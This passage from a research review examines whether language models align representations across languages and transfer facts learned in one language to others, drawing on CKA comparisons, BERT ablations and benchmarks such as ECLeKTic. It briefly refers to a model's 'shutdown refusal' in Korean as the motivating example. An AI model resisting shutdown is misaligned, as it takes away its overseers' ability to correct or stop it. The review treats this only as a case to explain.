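The two-stage model was much better at translation than the first model but scored almost the same on understanding. For Swahili, it beat the model trained on separate documents by 0.7 percentage points on understanding and 4.1 BLEU points on translation.

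These experiments measured how models use a translation in the prompt, not whether their representations align. They suggest why parallel data can greatly affect translation but have little effect on other tasks. A model can learn to find the matching passage and translate it without changing how it answers a French question that appears alone. For influence between languages, prompts without a translation are usually the more important case, since the Korean shutdown query doesn't come with an English version.

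### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in more than their conclusions.

| Study | Other languages | Change to the training text | Amount of text in each other language | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | German, Spanish, French | Removed documents with substantial mixing | 60 billion tokens | Small for sentences, larger for words |
| *On the limited utility of parallel data* | Finnish | Added up to 5% translated pairs | About 40 billion tokens | Faster early on, similar by the end |
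| Wang and colleagues | Chinese | Removed documents with any mixing | 0.6 billion tokens | Large |
| Rooryck and colleagues | Dutch, Chinese | Switched words and sentences in two-thirds of the text | About 33 million words | Small for Dutch, very large for Chinese |

Script is probably one reason for the disagreement. The studies that found small effects on sentences used languages in Latin script, which share names, numerals and many words with English. This shared text can connect two languages without translations. Rooryck and colleagues used the same amount of data and the same measure for Dutch and Chinese, but monolingual text produced good alignment only for Dutch. Dutch is also closely related to English, so its grammar may have helped too. Finnish uses the Latin alphabet and isn't closely related to English, but the Finnish experiment can't separate the two explanations because it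 didn't remove natural translations.

The amount of training is another likely reason. Rooryck and colleagues' models were trained on about 1.4 billion tokens, counting repetitions, while the Finnish models still benefited from added translations at up to about 40 billion tokens. If translations mainly speed up alignment, small models trained on little data will show a large benefit that disappears with more training. The induction heads described earlier followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues' model was trained on plenty of English but very little Chinese, so it may also have been at an early stage of learning Chinese.

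The filters also removed different things. Shao and colleagues' filter would probably have kept a long Chinese article that mentions Microsoft once, but Wang and colleagues' filter would have removed it. The larger effect in Chinese could therefore come from losing shared names, translations or half of the original Chinese documents. A filter that removed translations but kept names would help separate these causes.

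The evidence suggests that a model can align languages without seeing many translations, which counts against a strict version of the translation-alignment explanation. Related languages align well at the sentence level with very little bilingual text, and *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even separately trained monolingual models develop representations that researchers can align. The results better fit a weaker version, in which translations and coherent code-switching make the match between words more precise, help languages align sooner and matter most when the languages share little vocabulary.

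For English and Korean, this weaker version could still explain a large part of the influence. Korean has its own script and is unrelated to English, so Chinese is a closer comparison than German or Dutch, but the Chinese results come from models trained on very little Chinese. None of these studies combines different scripts, tens of billions of tokens in both languages and a thorough filter for bilingual text. So it's hard to tell whether a model like the one that produced the shutdown refusal needed translations to connect English and Korean, or whether translations just helped it connect them sooner.

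## Can languages align without translations or joint training?

Removing every translation from a multilingual corpus is difficult, but researchers can avoid the problem by training a separate model on each language. If translations create the structure that languages share, the representations in these models should have little in common.

### Why separate models might develop similar representations

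People who speak different languages mostly write about the same world. Ice is as cold in Seoul as in London, so the Korean words for "ice" and "cold" should occur together about as often, compared with chance, as the English words do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses regularities like this to argue for the hypothesis that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some train on text and others on images.

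The argument uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur near each other than their separate frequencies would predict:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)]

Suppose "ice" makes up 1 in 10,000 English words, but 1 in 500 of the words near "cold". The ratio is 20, so the PMI is about 3.0. Huh and colleagues show that one family of models, trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together, learns vectors whose inner products equal the PMI, up to a constant. If every Korean word had exactly one English counterpart and both corpora described the same events, the PMI values would be the same in both languages, and so would the inner products. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so one of these would place every Korean vector on its English counterpart.

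Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires an exact one-to-one correspondence, which real languages only approximate. The French "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and people in Seoul and London don't write about all the same events. Huh and colleagues also note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". A Korean translation can, so the argument should work better between languages than between text and images.

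*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed in 2013 that word vectors from different languages form similar shapes. A mapping between two languages' vectors, fitted on a bilingual dictionary, also matched words outside the dictionary. Later methods needed only a dictionary of numerals, or no dictionary, although the shapes match less well for distantly related languages.

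Wu, Conneau and colleagues extended this to BERT, a type of model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained separate BERT models on different languages and found that a rotation could match up their activations too. A grammar parser built on the English model's activations worked fairly well on the other models' rotated activations, though usually not as well as with a jointly trained model.

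### Nine models with nothing in common but their design

Zhou and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026, using models that predict the next token. Their main experiments use nine models from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language: English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese or Japanese. Each has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. The models have the same architecture but share no parameters, vocabulary or training text.

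The researchers ran sentences and their translations through pairs of models and compared the activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If *X* and *Y* contain the two models' activations, with one row per sentence and the average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

This is equivalent to listing how similar each sentence is to every other sentence in one model, doing the same in the other, and comparing the lists. A score of 1 means the lists match apart from overall scale, and 0 means they are unrelated. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change the score, because it doesn't change how similar the sentences are to one another.

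As a control, the researchers shuffled the sentences in one language so that none was paired with its translation. On FLORES, a standard set of translated sentences, the last-layer score averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. For individual words the scores were 0.38 and 0.03, so the models align much better on sentences than on words. Shao and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed bilingual documents from a joint model's training data.

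The score rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. It also varied by language pair, from 0.82 for English and German to 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Of the measures of language distance tested, difference in syntax predicted the score best (rank correlation −0.64). The result also held for five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that separate groups had developed for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Their scores averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

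### Rotating English activations into a German model

A high CKA score suggests that some mapping between two models exists, but doesn't show what it is. For each pair of languages, Zhou and colleagues fitted three kinds of mapping on about 4,000 translated sentences. They tested the mappings on about 1,000 others by checking whether the activation nearest to a mapped sentence belonged to its translation.

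| Mapping | Correct translation found | Mean squared error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 | 0.71 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Any linear mapping, plus a shift | 81.4% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The rotation is the least flexible of the three, yet it found the most translations. The other two can stretch some directions more than others, which lowers the error but distorts the angles that the search depends on.

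The researchers then tested whether a model could use another model's rotated activations. For example, the English model read "The capital of France is" while the German model read the equivalent sentence about Japan. The researchers replaced the German model's activation for "Japan" with the rotated English activation for "France", from a chosen layer onward. They counted the test as a success if the German model then gave a higher probability to the first token of "Paris".

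Success rates ranged from 66 to 85 per cent across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, with 870 pairs of countries for each. Copying an activation within the same model succeeded 76 to 98 per cent of the time, and random vectors with similar statistics succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. English activations without the rotation did worse than the random vectors. The 85 per cent for German is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the German rate was 79.7 per cent, compared with 48.5 for random vectors. The same rotation also beat random vectors for six other kinds of fact, though three of those sets were too small to be conclusive.

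Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the prediction to the English model's answer, but their measure requires only that this answer become more likely, even if the original answer remains likelier. They excluded the more flexible linear mapping from this test because it raised the probability of both capitals, often favouring the original. Their reported success rates for the rotation don't measure whether it favoured the English model's answer over the original.

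It's also unclear whether the English activation carried the whole fact or only the concept of France, with "Paris" coming from the German model's own training. Even in the second case, the German model would be using a concept from a model with which it shares no parameters. But showing that the fact itself was transferred would require a test with a fact that only the English model had learned.

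### Could something else explain the match?

To check whether the training text was strictly monolingual, Zhou and colleagues ran a language classifier on 5,000 lines sampled from each corpus. English made up at most 0.1 per cent of the lines in the other eight languages, or about 1 megabyte in 1,000. That is less than the smallest corpus on which they measured any alignment. A Swahili corpus used in a secondary test contained more English, about 1.5 per cent.

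This makes stray English an unlikely explanation, but the audit can't detect text translated from English into German, since it is all in German. The two corpora could therefore contain some of the same articles. This would not teach either model which words correspond, but it could make the corpora's statistics more alike.

The translations used to fit the rotation helped the researchers find the match between languages but did not create it. A rotation can't change how one language's sentences relate to one another, and memorising 4,000 pairs would not help with new ones. The rotation also worked without refitting on the capital-city questions, which were a different task. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test methods that work without translations, as the dictionary-free methods for word vectors do.

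In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that CKA similarity scores tend to be higher for wider models even when their activations are unrelated, and that choosing the best-matching layers inflates the scores further. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence between language and image models disappeared, though items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in the other. Their correction uses shuffled pairs, as Zhou and colleagues' control does. If that control's score of 0.17 is treated as zero, the cross-lingual score of 0.78 falls only to (0.78 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.73.

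*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models can have a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' architecture. Shuffling controls for architecture, but not for everything translations share, such as sentence length, which even an untrained model might represent. But when Wu, Conneau and colleagues compared trained and untrained models across languages, the untrained ones scored lower.

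Agreement may also be limited to broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in an image model and a language model. The share was 13.5 per cent among 1,024 items but 0.8 per cent among 15 million, where finding the same neighbours requires much finer agreement. Alignment between languages may have a milder version of this problem. When Zhou and colleagues searched about five times as many sentences, by including those used for fitting, the rotation's success rate fell from 88.7 to 77.5 per cent.

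For these reasons, the patching test is better evidence than CKA. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives comparable evidence for language and image models. In that paper, a rotation maps a direction that makes a language model more likely to produce a word to one that raises an image classifier's score for the matching object. The rotation also works for words that the researchers didn't use to fit it.

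### Alignable is not the same as aligned

Two sets of representations are alignable if an external mapping would match them, and aligned if they already match inside a single model. The Goldfish models are alignable but not aligned, since the search without the rotation found only 0.2 per cent of translations. CKA can't detect this difference because it is 0.71 with or without the rotation.

Training on English can change a Korean answer through shared concepts only if the representations are aligned, because the effect of a training step depends on how much the two activations overlap. If the model represents coldness as (3, 0) in English and (0, 3) in Korean, the activations don't overlap. Rotating one of them by 90 degrees would make them identical, but the training step doesn't apply that rotation. With separate models, the effect is zero because training the English model leaves the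 Korean model's parameters unchanged.

A multilingual model could learn to make the turn on its own. For example, its early layers could convert Korean activations into the coordinates that English uses, so that everything the later layers learned would apply to both languages. But training doesn't guarantee this. English and a copy of English with its own tokens can be aligned perfectly, yet in the earlier experiment on language imbalance, their gradients were barely similar when the training data contained equal amounts of each.

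### When does joint training align languages?

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages without deliberately added translations. After fine-tuning on a task in one language, it can often do the same task in others. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested it on recognising names and found scores between 40 and 70 per cent even between languages with almost no tokens in common. An English-only BERT scored close to zero when the two languages used different scripts.

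In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019), K, Wang and colleagues tested the role of shared tokens directly by replacing every English character with a different symbol. They trained models on this "Fake-English" and one other language, then fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Using Fake-English instead of ordinary English lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points for Spanish, 0.5 for Hindi and 0.7 for Russian. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) reports that studies of natural language pairs conflict on whether shared vocabulary helps.

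Word order mattered more. Heavily shuffling the words within each sentence during pretraining lowered accuracy from 70.9 to 62.5 per cent for Spanish and from 59.6 to 43.1 per cent for Hindi. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. When K and colleagues instead replaced the sentences with words drawn at random according to their overall frequency, accuracy fell almost to chance. Shuffled sentences still show which words occur together, the information the PMI argument relies on.

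Wu, Conneau and colleagues went further by giving the two languages separate parts of the model. The table shows accuracy on the same task after fine-tuning in English. Each row from the third onward also separates the parts named in the row above.

| What the languages don't share | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: everything is shared | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| Tokens | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
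| Embeddings and output layer | 72.7% | 63.6% | 60.8% |
| First three of eight layers | 69.2% | 61.7% | 56.4% |
| First six of eight layers | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

The third row is important for the translation-alignment explanation because each language has its own tokens throughout its corpus. Even an English phrase in a Chinese article is encoded with Chinese tokens. The model therefore never reads a document that contains tokens from both its English and Chinese corpora, so it can't learn to match them from translations or code-switching. It still reached 60.8 per cent in Chinese.

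Joint training can therefore align languages without bilingual documents, at least well enough for this task. Doshi and colleagues theorize that alignment depends on code-switched text, but here shared layers seem to have been enough. Wu, Conneau and colleagues suggest that a model saves capacity by using the same representations for text with similar meanings. The alignment may still be coarse. Rooryck and colleagues' models rarely matched English and Chinese sentences after training on monolingual documents, and judging whether one sentence follows from another may not require such exact matches.

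In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) show how easily alignment can fail. They trained a very small BERT on the New Testament in English and a version of Fake-English, then scored how often it matched sentences and words with their counterparts in the other language. The original model scored 0.70 out of 1. The score fell to 0.30 when each language had its own position embeddings, which encode where a token is in a sentence. It fell to 0.12 when they also gave each language its own special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word, and stopped sometimes replacing words with random ones, which could come from either language. A much larger model with all these changes scored 0.00, even though it predicted its training text well in both languages.

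Reversing the word order of every Fake-English sentence lowered the score to 0.01. The reversed text has the same words near each other, and therefore the same PMI, so similar co-occurrence doesn't guarantee alignment. Training on different halves of the New Testament in the two languages lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.25, so having the same content in both languages can help even if no document contains both versions.

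These results seem to conflict with the table, where separate embeddings did much less damage. When Dufter and Schütze repeated the three changes with real languages, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 57 to 37 per cent for German and from 45 to 38 per cent for Hindi, both close to chance. The length of training may explain the difference, since these models went through their data only twice and alignment appeared late in training in the Fake-English experiments.

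Dufter and Schütze also used the similar structure of languages to improve alignment within a single model. They trained separate word vectors for each language and matched them by that structure alone, without a dictionary or translations. When they then hid a word from BERT during training, they sometimes replaced it with a word from another language that had a nearby vector. This raised accuracy from 57 to 61 per cent for German and from 45 to 54 per cent for Hindi.

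## If concepts are shared, why do many facts fail to cross languages?

A model whose languages are aligned can still fail to answer a Korean question about a fact that appeared only in its English training data. Researchers can measure this without influence scores by adding a fact to the training data in one language, or removing it from the data in another, and testing whether the trained model can answer questions about it.

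### What is a foreign exposure worth?

Gaber and colleagues did this with the invented facts described earlier, such as the one about Cultramive's silver-plated bicycles. Their score compares how much reading a fact in the foreign language helps with how much reading it in the language of the question does.

Suppose 1,000 Korean exposures raise a model's accuracy on Korean questions from 35 to 85 per cent, a gain of 0.05 points per exposure. If 1,000 English exposures raise it only from 35 to 40 per cent, the gain is 0.005 points per exposure. The score is 100 × 0.005 / 0.05 = 10 per cent, which means ten English exposures raise accuracy as much as one Korean exposure.

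The researchers trained each model on equal amounts of two languages, tested it with four-option questions and averaged the scores for the two directions.

| Languages | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |

For English questions in the small English–Arabic model, the fitted line shows a gain of about 49 percentage points from 1,000 English exposures and 0.3 points from 1,000 Arabic ones. The true value of the 0.9 per cent score could be zero (95 per cent confidence interval −5.5 to 7.4). Gaber and colleagues trained only one model per setting and warn against interpreting differences of a few points, so the rise to 5.9 per cent is weak evidence that larger models transfer more.

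Although the invented facts mostly did not transfer between the languages, training on Arabic text did improve the small model's English. Its perplexity on English was 19.5, compared with 20.5 for a model trained on only the English half of the data.

Two methods meant to align languages made little difference. Swapping words between English and Arabic in some documents gave a score of at most 2.2 per cent, and training the model to give matching passages similar activations gave at most 2.5 per cent. Both methods left the documents about invented facts unchanged, so the model never saw an invented name next to its counterpart in the other language.

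### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and much else, so their low score could have many causes. Comparing the two copies of English with separate tokens removes most of these differences. Their score was −2.6 per cent, which Gaber and colleagues interpret as no transfer, because noise can push an estimate slightly below zero. A 7-billion-parameter model scored −1.5 per cent. Giving the small model the same documents in both copies, apart from the invented facts, raised its score only to −0.1 per cent.

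The two sets of token embeddings were not aligned, but a linear mapping could align them. After a correction for chance, matching tokens had a cosine similarity of only 0.01. Fitting the mapping on some of the tokens raised the similarity of the others to 0.56.

The researchers then connected the copies in several ways. One was to tie part of each embedding, so that matching tokens shared those values throughout training.

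| Connection between the copies | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −2.6% |
| 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% |
| Embeddings identical at the start, then free to change | 78.6% |
| Words swapped between copies in 60% of documents | 71.8% |
| Only the 2% most frequent tokens shared | 59.9% |

Transfer rises abruptly somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent tying. The last row shows that transfer doesn't require the copies to share most of their vocabulary. The most frequent 2 per cent of tokens make up about half of the text, and sharing them was apparently enough to help connect many of the other tokens.

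Gaber and colleagues conclude that separate tokens are a fundamental barrier to sharing knowledge. Their experiment shows that separate tokens can be enough to prevent transfer, but the equal split of training data between the copies may also matter. In the earlier experiment on language imbalance, the gradients for English and its copy were much more similar when one of them dominated the training data. Some kinds of transfer also occur despite separate tokens, since the BERT models with separate embeddings for each language could still perform a sentence-inference task in Chinese after learning it in English.

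### Translating Arabic word by word

If separate tokens cause the problem, giving two natural languages the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one while keeping the Arabic word order. One sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". When several Arabic words had the same English translation, they added numbers so that a program could recover the original text.

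| Languages | Parameters | Original text | Word-by-word translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The shared tokens had to match in meaning. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that it replaced Arabic words with unrelated English ones, the score for English and Arabic was 3.0 per cent. When they only respelled the Arabic in Latin letters, it was −0.3 per cent. These results count against the simplest surface explanation, that any shared tokens would carry influence. They fit translation alignment better, because the dictionary gave the model correspondences it had not learned by itself.

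Even after translation, an exposure in the other language was worth at most about a quarter of a native one, so separate tokens can't be the only obstacle between natural languages. Names may be another. An invented name like "Cultramive" would presumably not be in the dictionary, so the program would respell its Arabic form letter by letter. The result could look different from the English name, and the model would have to learn that both refer to the same company. But a name has matching tokens in the two copies of English. This difference might explain why swapping words worked well for the copies and badly for Arabic.

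A second set of invented facts, about people with common names, gives some evidence that unfamiliar names are not the main obstacle. If they were, these facts should have crossed more easily, but they scored 1.3 per cent for ordinary English and Arabic and 8.7 per cent after word-by-word translation. These results are noisier, because models answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly without having read the facts.

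The percentages also depend on how the researchers fit the data. They calculate the score as if every exposure added the same amount of accuracy, but the first few hundred add the most. A curve that allows for this fits better, and it lowers the score for word-by-word Arabic from 12.6 to 0.49 per cent. This means that 1,000 foreign exposures add as much accuracy as about five native ones, rather than about 126. The settings rank in mostly the same order either way, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual scores.

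### Removing real facts from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed real facts from the training text. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They then tested 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death. For each fact, the model scores five versions of a sentence, each with a different answer, and the researchers count the most probable version as its choice.

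The table shows accuracy in Persian when the wrong answers were chosen to be difficult. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, but the original English model chose the right Persian sentence 26 per cent of the time before any training on Persian, so 26 per cent is a more realistic baseline.

| Persian training text | Facts the model got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
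|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Removing only the sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton leaves other clues, since a document can name Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. The stricter removal is a better test, and it lowered accuracy much more than removing random text did. The drop therefore came from the missing facts rather than from having less Persian training text.

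Some knowledge did seem to cross. After the stricter removal, the model scored 15.5 points higher in Persian on facts it got right in English than on facts it got wrong in English. For the model without Persian training, the difference was only 3.4 points.

Oji and colleagues also separated general facts from those about Persian-related subjects, such as Iranian historical figures. Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 41.5 per cent of the general ones right in Persian, but only 25.0 per cent of the Persian-related ones. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know a general fact, with the same 27.4 per cent accuracy as the model that had no Persian training, it would have known about 19 per cent of these general facts in Persian.

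The result for Persian-related facts is weak evidence about a barrier between languages. The model got only 21.1 per cent of them right in English, about the same as guessing. The score of 25.0 per cent is therefore based on about 24 facts, many of which the model may not have known.

How often a subject appears in the English training text explains much of this. The typical general subject appeared about 196,000 times, while the typical Persian-related subject appeared 284 times. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at close to the baseline rate, while those with 100,000 to 10 million reached 46 to 51 per cent. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, the model trained on the complete Persian text did much better, scoring 82 per cent.

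Easier wrong answers made transfer look much better. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, the difficult wrong answers included other Iranian cities. With wrong answers drawn at random from other facts of the same type, scores rose to 48.7 per cent for general facts and 55.2 per cent for Persian-related ones. A model can then pick the only Iranian city on the list because the person's name sounds Persian. Even the model without Persian training scored 44.2 per cent on the Persian-related facts in this version.

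The stricter removal also prevents the model from learning how to write Einstein's name in Persian, so the researchers trained another model with neutral sentences that contained the name but no facts. Its overall accuracy in Persian was 28.0 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent for the model trained without these sentences. Names may still matter, because a neutral sentence can teach the model the spelling without showing who Einstein is, and the repeated sentences may have done some harm.

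### Which facts seem to cross?

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer without changing a model's training data. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many checkpoints of OLMo-7B, which was trained mostly on English. They also counted how many training documents mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer in each language.

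How often a fact appeared strongly predicted whether the model knew it, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the count and the rate of correct answers. To find exceptions, the researchers identified the count that best separated correct from incorrect answers in each language, then examined the facts below it that the model still got right. In Korean, 238 of 1,197 facts were exceptions of this kind.

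Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English. Many involved facts about named entities that have few possible answers, such as the continent a place is on or a person's religion. Transfer also helped languages in non-Latin scripts with facts about musical instruments and manufacturers. It helped languages in Latin script with more types of fact, perhaps because they share many names with English.

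Some of these answers could have other explanations. A model might guess a continent from the form of a place name, a kind of shortcut that difficult wrong answers are meant to prevent. OLMo could also have learned some of its "low-frequency" facts directly from Korean text, since the cut-off for Korean was about 400 documents, which is not especially rare. In the experiments with invented facts, a few hundred exposures were enough for a model to learn most of what it would ever learn about a fact.

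They also compared the model's activations for each question with those for its English version. The activations were more similar for questions the model got right despite low counts than for questions it got wrong. But during training, the activations for the questions it got wrong also became more similar to the English ones, and the model still didn't learn the facts. Similar activations may make transfer easier, but they were not enough for these facts.

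### Results from larger models

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that works on commercial models whose training data is secret. It uses facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known in German but rarely appears in other languages. The researchers translated each question into the other 11 languages and asked models to answer from memory.

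Google Research's *ECLeKTic* measures transfer as the percentage of questions a model gets right in another language, out of those it gets right in the original language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65.0 per cent, with results ranging from 100 per cent for German questions asked in Indonesian to 23.5 per cent for Portuguese questions asked in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 77.0 per cent.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in this score in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, in every language. Its transfer score is only 50 per cent, even though it does equally well in every language, because it will miss half of the questions it got right when it is asked them again. They instead ask each question ten times per language and fit a line that predicts the success rate in the other languages from the rate in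 the original one. A slope of 100 per cent means that the model does as well in the other languages as in the original.

The table gives this slope for ECLeKTic, an exam that combines knowledge with reasoning, and school mathematics problems.

| Model | Facts (ECLeKTic) | Exam questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 90.6% | 97.4% |
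| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.5% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.6% | 84.7% | 98.4% |

In all four models, reasoning carries over to other languages better than facts do. Companies have since released stronger models, so these results may understate what the best models can now do. Bajpai and colleagues also found that a difference in script mattered for facts but made almost no difference on the other two tests. Averaged over 20 models, the slope for facts was 79.1 per cent between languages with the same script and 61.7 per cent between languages with different scripts.

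These percentages are far higher than the 5.9 per cent in the experiment with invented facts, but they measure different things. Gaber and colleagues' score compares the effect of seeing a fact in another language with the effect of seeing it in the language tested, while ECLeKTic measures whether the final answer is right. At 5.9 per cent, 1,000 exposures to a fact in German would have the same effect as 59 in Korean, which might be enough for a model to answer the question. Also, a fact with no Korean Wikipedia article may still appear elsewhere in the Korean training data.

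Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its slope on ECLeKTic from 60.4 to 81.7 per cent. About 95 per cent of its reasoning text was in English, whatever the language of the question. Some of the transfer in these tests may therefore come from reasoning at the time of answering, rather than from storing the fact in a form the model can retrieve directly in any language.

### Where does recall fail?

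Large models rarely have trouble reading a fact in one language and stating it in another. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia text in its original language, the share of questions it answered correctly in both languages rose from 34.5 to 94.3 per cent. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on facts too recent for them to have learned. When only a foreign-language document contained the answer, the commercial models used it about equally well whether the question was in that language or in English, but three smaller open models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

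Consistency is a separate problem. When the two documents contradicted each other, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question, so the same question could get different answers in Korean and English.

In ECLeKTic, then, the difficulty seems to be finding the fact in memory. One cause is that the model doesn't connect an entity's names in different languages. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* by starting the model's reasoning with the entity's name in its original language, and comparing the results with those from the same opening words without the name. The table shows how much worse each model did on ECLeKTic when the question was in a different script from the original.

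| Model | Gap without the name | Gap with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 6.6 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5 points | 4.4 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

Unmatched names therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Bandarkar and colleagues also trained two models to consider how translation might have changed a name. This helped slightly, mostly on questions in a different script. Evidently, the models had stored some facts that they failed to retrieve before this training.

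Another possible cause is that the model looks up a fact before its activations reach the layers that languages share. Suppose an early layer responds to the English spelling of "Cultramive" by adding information about bicycles. The Korean spelling would not trigger that step, even if later layers represented bicycles the same way in both languages. Supplying the original name would help here too, so the naming experiment can't distinguish early lookup from a failure to match names. A patching experiment could distinguish them by copying the name's activation from an English prompt into a Korean one at each layer. Early lookup would be supported if the Korean answer became correct only when the copied activation came from a layer after the lookup.

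The model might also recall the fact but fail to express it in the language of the question. This is unlikely to explain most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors, since it could usually answer in the right language after reading the article. It is less of a problem in the experiments with invented facts and Persian text, where the model only had to assign the correct option a higher probability than the others. It may matter more for particular languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred 78.6 per cent of facts out of Hindi but only 59.6 per cent into it, although a weaker understanding of Hindi questions could also explain this gap.

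The controlled experiments used small models, which is another reason to be cautious about their results, especially since Grosse and colleagues found that influence between languages grew with model size. On ECLeKTic, the slope rose from 48.2 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 64.1 per cent at 12 billion, but was no higher at 27 billion. Goldman and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen 2.5 improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters and only slightly after that. Larger models still answered more questions correctly, mainly because they knew more facts in the original language. These results don't suggest that increasing model size alone will close the gap.

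### Shared concepts, separate facts

A model can use the same concepts in two languages and still fail to recall in one language a fact it learned in the other. It may use the same features for companies, silver and bicycles in Korean and English, but to recall a fact about "Cultramive", it also has to connect those features to that name.

The earlier gradient calculation shows how this can happen. In an invented example, a layer has three coordinates, one for companies in general, one for the English name "Cultramive" and one for its Korean spelling. The activation is (1, 3, 0) for English text about the company and (1, 0, 3) for the Korean question. The two overlap by 1, while the English activation overlaps with itself by 10. If the error signals match, the English document has only 10 per cent as much influence on the Korean question as on the same question in English. In the "Ice is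 cold" example, the activations overlapped by 9 out of 10 because most of each activation represented a shared concept.

The remaining 10 per cent also helps little, because it passes through the coordinate for companies in general and so makes silver-plated bicycles a more likely answer for every company. To learn the fact about Cultramive in both languages, the model would need to use the same coordinate for both spellings.

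This fits the high overlap of features between translated paragraphs. Most concepts in a paragraph are common, so a model can use nearly the same features for both versions even if it treats one unfamiliar name differently. It also fits the better results in mathematics, because a school problem about buying apples doesn't depend on knowing a particular person or company. Facts about famous people should cross more easily, because the model has more opportunities in training to connect their names across languages.

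Names can't be the whole explanation, because scores were also low for invented people with common names, and a gap remained after researchers supplied the original names. Some of the small models may also have lacked shared concepts. Between the two copies of English, even the embeddings of matching everyday words were unrelated. That is a more basic failure than in a large model that has the same concept of a bicycle in both languages but can't retrieve who sells it when asked in Korean.

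## Do values and dispositions trained in one language carry over to others?

A disposition, such as a tendency to avoid insults or to agree with the user, may cross languages more easily than a fact about Cultramive. To learn the fact, a model has to attach information to a new name, which may look different in each language. But training may be able to change a disposition just by strengthening or weakening features the model already uses in several languages.

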